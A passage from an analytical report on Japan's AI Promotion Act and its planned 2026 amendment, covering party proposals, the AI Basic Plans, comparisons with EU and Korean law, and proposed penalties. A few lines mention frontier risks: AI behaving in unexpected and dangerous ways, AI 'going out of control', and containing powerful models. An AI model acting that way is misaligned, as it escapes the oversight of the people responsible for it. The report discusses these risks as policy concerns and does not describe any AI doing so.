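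The Communist Party objected to the bill mainly over military AI, not penalties. Satoshi Inoue, one of its upper house members, wanted the bill to ban the military use of AI. He argued that the bill would help Japan develop weapons capable of finding and killing people, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Inoue calls for ban on military use of AI* (2025). Inoue asked whether the Defence Ministry would let the army become more lethal, as the US defence secretary had urged. A ministry official replied that greater lethality would be one factor in reducing Japan's own casualties, and did not rule out military AI. The Act, which calls AI important for national security, neither rules out military AI nor specifically authorises AI weapons.

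### Comparisons with the European Union and South Korea

Analysts abroad have mostly judged the Act by comparing it with stricter laws. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, calls it an "innovation-first" blueprint and places it at the opposite end of the range from the EU's AI Act, with South Korea's law in between. The table draws mainly on the forum's comparison.

| | Japan | South Korea | European Union |
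|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Economic growth through AI | Competitiveness and protection from risks | Protection of health, safety and basic rights |
| Banned uses of AI | None | None | Those with unacceptable risks |
| AI with special duties | None | "High-impact" and generative AI | High-risk AI and general-purpose models, with extra duties for models posing "systemic risk" |
| Main duties on companies | Cooperate with government measures | Manage risks, explain results and ensure human oversight of high-impact AI | Manage risks, document systems and control quality for high-risk AI |
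| Maximum fine | None | 30 million won (about $21,000) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

The EU's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk is the closest equivalent to the models the LDP wanted to regulate in 2024. South Korea's example suggests that whether a law includes a fine matters less than the size of the fine and the other powers officials have. A large developer could easily afford a $21,000 fine, but South Korean officials can also issue corrective orders.

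In his second CSIS paper, Habuka defends the Japanese approach as "agile governance", in which the government makes rules, watches the results and revises them as technology changes. He is well informed but not a detached observer, having addressed the LDP's AI Project Team. He describes the Act as a repeating cycle in which the government adopts a plan, carries it out with companies and researchers, studies how AI is developing and what has gone wrong, and uses the findings to change its guidelines, laws or plan.

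According to Habuka, the main difference from the EU is what triggers enforcement. European regulators can act when the provider of a high-risk system fails to follow a required process, such as keeping technical documents. In Japan similar processes are voluntary, and enforcement depends on whether a harmful outcome has occurred. He also suggests a cultural reason for the difference, which is that Europeans insist that AI remain a tool under human control, while the Japanese are more comfortable with it as something like an equal. This is speculative, and the government's economic reasons are enough to explain the Act.

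The EU, for example, treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk and imposes extra duties on it. The Japan Association of New Economy wanted the new law not to cover such systems because Japan's moneylending and instalment sales laws already do. This is a reasonable argument for the Japanese approach, since a regulator already supervises the lenders, and if a system produces unfair decisions, the lender can correct them and officials can revise the rules.

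The approach is much less convincing for severe risks from frontier models. If a model helps someone carry out a devastating attack, the government may learn what rule it needed only after the attack. The cycle also depends on good information, which the government cannot compel companies to provide under the Act. Habuka suggests using the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process to investigate advanced models, but companies take part voluntarily, so a developer unwilling to answer the Japanese government may also choose not to report there.

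### Responses to the slogan

The slogan "most AI-friendly country" began with the LDP, but foreign analysts often attribute it to the government, which soon adopted a similar aim. The government's English summary of the law, in Japanese Law Translation's outline of the Act, refers to becoming the "friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". One respondent to the consultation proposed that Japan aim instead to be the country with the least anxiety about generative AI, and the government said it had noted the suggestion.

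Selen Dogan Kosterit (2025), in *Japan's AI Promotion Act*, sees the Act as a retreat from the strong regulation the government preferred in early 2024. This exaggerates the change, because the LDP had asked only for minimal rules on the riskiest models and its white paper already used the "most AI-friendly country" slogan. She is right about the direction of the change, though. She also identifies deepfakes and the lack of penalties as remaining gaps.

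Three scholars at RMIT University in Melbourne expressed doubts about the slogan before the bill existed. In *Can Japan Become the 'World's Most AI-friendly Country'?*, published in The Diplomat in October 2024, they reported a concern that Japanese AI companies could face restrictions in Europe and the United States if Japan's rules were considered too weak there. The concern about the United States became much weaker when Trump repealed Biden's executive order. The concern about Europe still matters because Japanese companies that sell AI in the EU must follow EU rules regardless of Japanese law, and a light Japanese law does little to prepare them.

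The same scholars were optimistic about AI use in Japan, citing a report that 82 percent of Japanese businesses had fully or partly adopted AI or were running pilots, compared with 61 percent in the United States. In the government's figures, Japanese businesses were far behind American ones in using generative AI. The two surveys measured different things, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about how far Japan lags.

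Much of what would make Japan friendly to AI lies outside the Act. Habuka points to copyright rules that let developers train models on protected works under certain conditions, and to proposals to relax consent requirements for personal data. By May 2025 the government had also revised 7,983 of 8,162 rules that hindered digital technology, such as requirements for visual inspections by people. But as Habuka acknowledges, the revised rules do not specify which AI systems are good enough to replace human inspectors, or who is liable if one fails. He expects businesses to have difficulty using AI for such work until the government answers those questions.

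## From the slogan as state policy to calls for fines, late 2025 to December 2026

On 23 December 2025, two months after Sanae Takaichi replaced Ishiba as prime minister, the Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan, the national plan that the Act requires. The opening chapter of the Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) has the LDP's slogan in its title, so becoming "the most AI-friendly country in the world" was now state policy.

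### The first AI Basic Plan

The government paired the slogan with "Trustworthy AI". It acknowledged that people were understandably anxious about false outputs, discrimination, crime and cyberattacks, and argued that they would try AI if officials identified such risks quickly and dealt with them. It also argued that wider use would produce data from Japanese factories, hospitals and laboratories that would help developers build better AI. The LDP had argued much the same in 2024, but its proposals for making AI trustworthy included legal duties for the riskiest models. The government relied instead on guidelines, technical evaluation by Japan AISI and its power to gather information under the Act.

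The plan also promised a bill to relax the consent rules for personal data, which the Diet has since passed. Once the law takes effect, companies will be able to share personal data without consent if the recipients use it only for AI development or other work that counts as producing statistics. In July 2026 officials were still preparing the detailed regulations. The law penalizes violations of the exemption's conditions. The government was therefore willing to include penalties in a measure meant to help AI developers, which weakens the general claim that penalties conflict with promoting AI.

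The plan sets no numerical targets for public use of AI or private investment against which the slogan could be checked. The government promised only to choose "appropriate benchmarks" and monitor them. The available evidence on progress is mixed. By July 2026 the government had introduced its own AI system, GENAI, to 180,000 of its employees, and AI use was growing quickly in large companies and research institutions. But *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Government of Japan, 2026) acknowledges that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment. The Liberal Democratic Party's 2026 white paper noted that Japanese schools ranked 54th of 55 in an OECD comparison of AI use.

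Figures for 2025 show that Japan was falling further behind when the government adopted the slogan. They can hardly measure the effect of the plan, which came at the end of that year, or of the Act, most of which took effect in June.

Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 include a forecast that AI-related investment, such as spending on data centres, will triple from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029. The main economic reason they give for promoting AI is the decline in the working-age population, which outside Tokyo has fallen by about a fifth, or some 15 million people, in 30 years. The slides include an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could reduce working hours by an average of 17.2 percent, equivalent to the work of about 12 million people.

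### The proposal to test frontier models in Japan

The plan's clearest numerical commitment was to double the staff of Japan AISI immediately. The LDP had asked for this four days earlier, in an urgent proposal of 19 December 2025. The party wanted AI developers around the world to commission the institute to evaluate their frontier models before announcing or releasing them. Japan AISI would at first work with other public bodies and private organisations, and later build its own capacity for testing and research. It would also sign cooperation agreements with the main developers and become better at evaluating how AI affects cybersecurity.

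The party set the British institute as the benchmark and asked the government to increase Japan AISI's staff from 30 to 60 as a first step. Every ministry would lend it employees, and it could pay specialists more than civil servants earn. The Cabinet Office would share responsibility for the institute with the ministries already in charge and fund it together with the industry ministry. According to the government's plan, the British institute had about 200 staff, more than three times the 60 proposed for Japan AISI, and an initial budget of about £100 million, or 20 billion yen.

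Under this proposal, developers would decide whether to commission testing. Japan AISI would therefore need enough expertise to make its evaluations worth commissioning, so the staffing requests were central to the proposal.

It is unclear how much of this has happened. In May 2026 the party was still asking for more staff, secondments from every ministry, higher pay and secure funding, which suggests it was not satisfied with progress. In July the government said it had strengthened the institute, but promised again to expand it and gave no headcount or budget. Neither the party's chapter on governance nor the July plan names a developer that has commissioned a test before release.

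The proposal became more urgent in April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model could find large numbers of unknown software vulnerabilities by itself. In May, the party cited this as evidence that Japan had to strengthen its defences. In the July plan, the government said it wanted Japan AISI to evaluate frontier models proactively to deter threats to national security.

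### AI White Paper 2.0

The LDP's AI and web3 Subcommittee published *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* on 19 May 2026. The subcommittee's guests since October had included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Okada, Tonomura and Ikegai, three of the five lawyers and academics who drafted the Responsible AI bill, belonged to its working group.

The party proposed a new national goal, an "AI-driven nation". It called the "most AI-friendly" slogan the banner of its strategy over the previous three years, and argued that extending that strategy was no longer enough because of the arrival of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks without instructions at every step. The party said Japan would have to redesign its industry, administration, daily life and national security on the assumption that such agents exist.

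The party organised the paper around three changes in thinking. Japan should seek "AI sovereignty", meaning enough control over chips, computing power, data and electricity to avoid depending on any one country or company, without trying to make everything at home. It should ask what only humans can do, and prepare for job losses and career changes. It should also stop treating AI policy as a choice between more and less regulation.

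The party argued that regulation alone cannot make powerful AI safe. It wanted to combine rules with technical controls, such as model evaluation and auditing, and with better knowledge among users. It still wanted legislators to keep reviewing and updating hard law before harm occurs. It wrote that Japan usually starts work on a law only after a serious accident or other harm, and that AI is changing too fast for this to continue.

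That departs clearly from the 2025 Interim Report, which treated legislation as a fallback. It also addresses the main weakness in Habuka's defence of the Act, which is that a necessary rule might come only after a disaster.

The requests that follow are more cautious. The party asked the Cabinet Office to consider stronger measures, "including penalties", for companies that act in bad faith and ignore requests under Article 16, the part of the Act on inquiries and guidance. A company would face a penalty for refusing to cooperate, but not merely for releasing an untested model or because its model caused harm. The party's reason, the same as the one behind the 2024 bill, was that in an emergency Japan must not have less information than the United States, Europe and China, whose governments have broad legal powers. Until the law changed, the party wanted the Cabinet Office to use its existing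 powers actively.

The request for penalties extends beyond frontier models. The party opened the chapter with deepfakes and copyright infringement, then turned to AI agents whose malfunctions could threaten people's lives, property and national security. In a separate chapter on creators, it asked the Cabinet Office to put questions, including about training data, to providers whose AI often generates infringing material. As the enforcement proposal is worded, a provider that refused in bad faith to answer could face a penalty. But the party argued for penalties mainly by pointing to emergencies. For creators, it asked only for guidance, advice and other measures under the Act, along with help in enforcing their rights. It was also willing to consider binding legislation against the unauthorised use of performers' voices.

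The party also revived part of its 2024 safety proposal in weaker form. In 2024 it had asked the government to establish a legal framework for models with extremely high risks. Now it asked the Cabinet Office to keep examining whether operators of AI with "particularly high importance as social infrastructure" should report on their safety arrangements. This new category might include a modest system that runs a power grid but exclude a powerful new model with few users. The party described the Responsible AI bill as the foundation of the Act, although the Act contains none of the bill's specific duties on developers.

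The party went further on international policy than it had in 2024. It wanted the communications ministry to lead talks on when to audit particularly powerful models and how to contain them if they became a threat.

### The revised plan of July 2026

The government kept the slogan in its second AI Basic Plan but removed it from the chapter title. The new subtitle refers to a stronger nation, greater prosperity and Japan's "AI Transformation". The government also adopted the party's language of AI sovereignty and "responsible agile governance". It said it would focus on industry-specific AI and on robots and other machines that use AI.

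The revised plan has much more on agents and severe risks than the first, which mentioned cyberattacks but had little on the most capable models. The government warned of chains of malfunctions that cause large failures, uncertainty about who is responsible for an agent's actions, and cyberattacks in which AI finds a weakness, plans the attack and carries it out. It promised rules for public bodies that use agents, further study of liability, and the use of frontier models to look for vulnerabilities in important government systems.

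The government only partly adopted the party's enforcement proposals. It promised to make inquiries under Article 16 more quickly and flexibly, and to review the Act "proactively and continuously" because of frontier AI. It proposed neither penalties for companies that ignore those inquiries nor a duty to report on safety. But the commitment to review the Act left both possible, and the review began in the autumn.

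### The proposal to amend the Act

A Cabinet Office working group on the AI legal system first met on 28 October 2026. It discussed draft legal duties on 11 November and produced an outline on 18 November, according to *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026) on the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The government had already tried to use Article 16, and the working group noted that some businesses had not cooperated with its inquiries, without identifying the businesses or the inquiries. The lack of cooperation supports the doubts that SoftBank and the two Diet committees had raised about relying on guidance, but it does not show that the businesses were foreign.

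The group also cited growing concern since the start of 2026 about AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or that behaves in unexpected and dangerous ways. It pointed out that California and the EU already place duties on developers and providers. Its predecessors, who drafted the Responsible AI bill in 2024, had relied on the prospect of foreign laws.

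The working group still supported promoting AI. It thought it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use in general, and saw no need to change the basic aim of making Japan more competitive. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover most risks. The new duties would apply to providers, whether Japanese or foreign, whose AI services could play a central part in severe harm and were used to some extent by people in Japan. The group was reluctant to impose the same duties on companies that only build another provider's model into their products.

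The penalties would be "indirect". A provider would have a legal duty to take safety measures, but failing to take them would not lead directly to a penalty. It would be penalised for failing to report as required or for disobeying an order. The Responsible AI bill had left this question unclear, and this settles it in favour of the narrower version.

| | Responsible AI bill, 2024 | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Working group's outline, November 2026 |
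|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with special duties | Designated developers of large foundation models | None | Providers of high-performance AI services with some use in Japan |
| Safety duties | Systems for testing, security and five other tasks | None | Measures to keep AI safe, with details still open |
| Reporting | Regular reports on compliance | Cooperation with government measures | Reports after serious harm and at the state's request |
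| State's response | Corrections, further reports and inspections | Guidance and advice | Recommendations and orders |
| Penalties | For breaches of reporting duties or orders, and possibly of other duties | None | For breaches of reporting duties or orders |

The outline is close to the 2024 bill but, importantly, does not require regular reports. Under the outline, a company that released a model without testing whether it helps people attack hospitals would be breaking the law, and officials could order it to act before anyone was hurt. But they would first have to suspect a problem and ask. Under the 2024 bill, a routine report might have alerted them.

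The group also did not settle how to measure performance. Its comparison of foreign laws shows that the EU presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used at least 10^25 calculations, while California and some other American states set the threshold at 10^26. The Study Group had noted in 2025 that developers were building powerful models at modest scale, so a threshold based only on computation could miss some of the models that worry the government.

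Six companies gave their views on 11 November and disagreed on how far the law should go. Anthropic's Japanese branch called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including duties to report serious incidents and submit a risk report every six months. It wanted other countries to accept the same evaluations and reports, and Japan to count reports under the Hiroshima AI Process towards the legal duty. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that apply before release. It wanted to limit incident reports to cases such as those that actually caused serious damage in Japan, and to apply safety standards to companies of any size or nationality. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI developer, asked for protection of trade secrets and equal treatment of foreign services.

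The outline reflects many of these requests. The group promised to protect trade secrets, avoid duplicate reporting and keep the rules consistent with those abroad. But it did not adopt Google's position on duties before release, and would require providers to take safety measures even if no incident had occurred.

On 27 November the government presented an outline of the bill, which would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reported that officials apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, and that the government wanted to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet. Kyodo News, as relayed by the Chinese site IT Home, described the amendment as a response to threats including AI going out of control, a risk for which the Interim Report had proposed no law.

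Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders, up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections. The figures come from a small technology site and could change before the bill reaches the Diet. The maximum fine would be trivial for the largest developers. It would also be lower than the $1 million maximum under the American state laws in the working group's comparison, and far below the EU's maximum for general-purpose models, which is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Orders and the threat of prison might matter more, but Japan would have difficulty enforcing either abroad. According to an earlier Kyodo report relayed by IT Home, the government had yet to work out how to protect Japanese users if the law covered American developers.

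### Frontier AI abroad and deregulation at home

Takaichi called for closer international cooperation on AI safety at a meeting in France in November but did not sign the final document, according to *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026). Her own government was preparing legal duties for AI companies at the time, so opposition to regulation does not obviously explain her decision. Japan also has its own framework to promote, the Hiroshima AI Process, and the government wants to host an AI summit.

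The government kept working to remove obstacles to AI alongside the plans for penalties. In November its Regulatory Reform Promotion Council began discussing how to relax rules that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. The council aims to complete its recommendations around May 2027.
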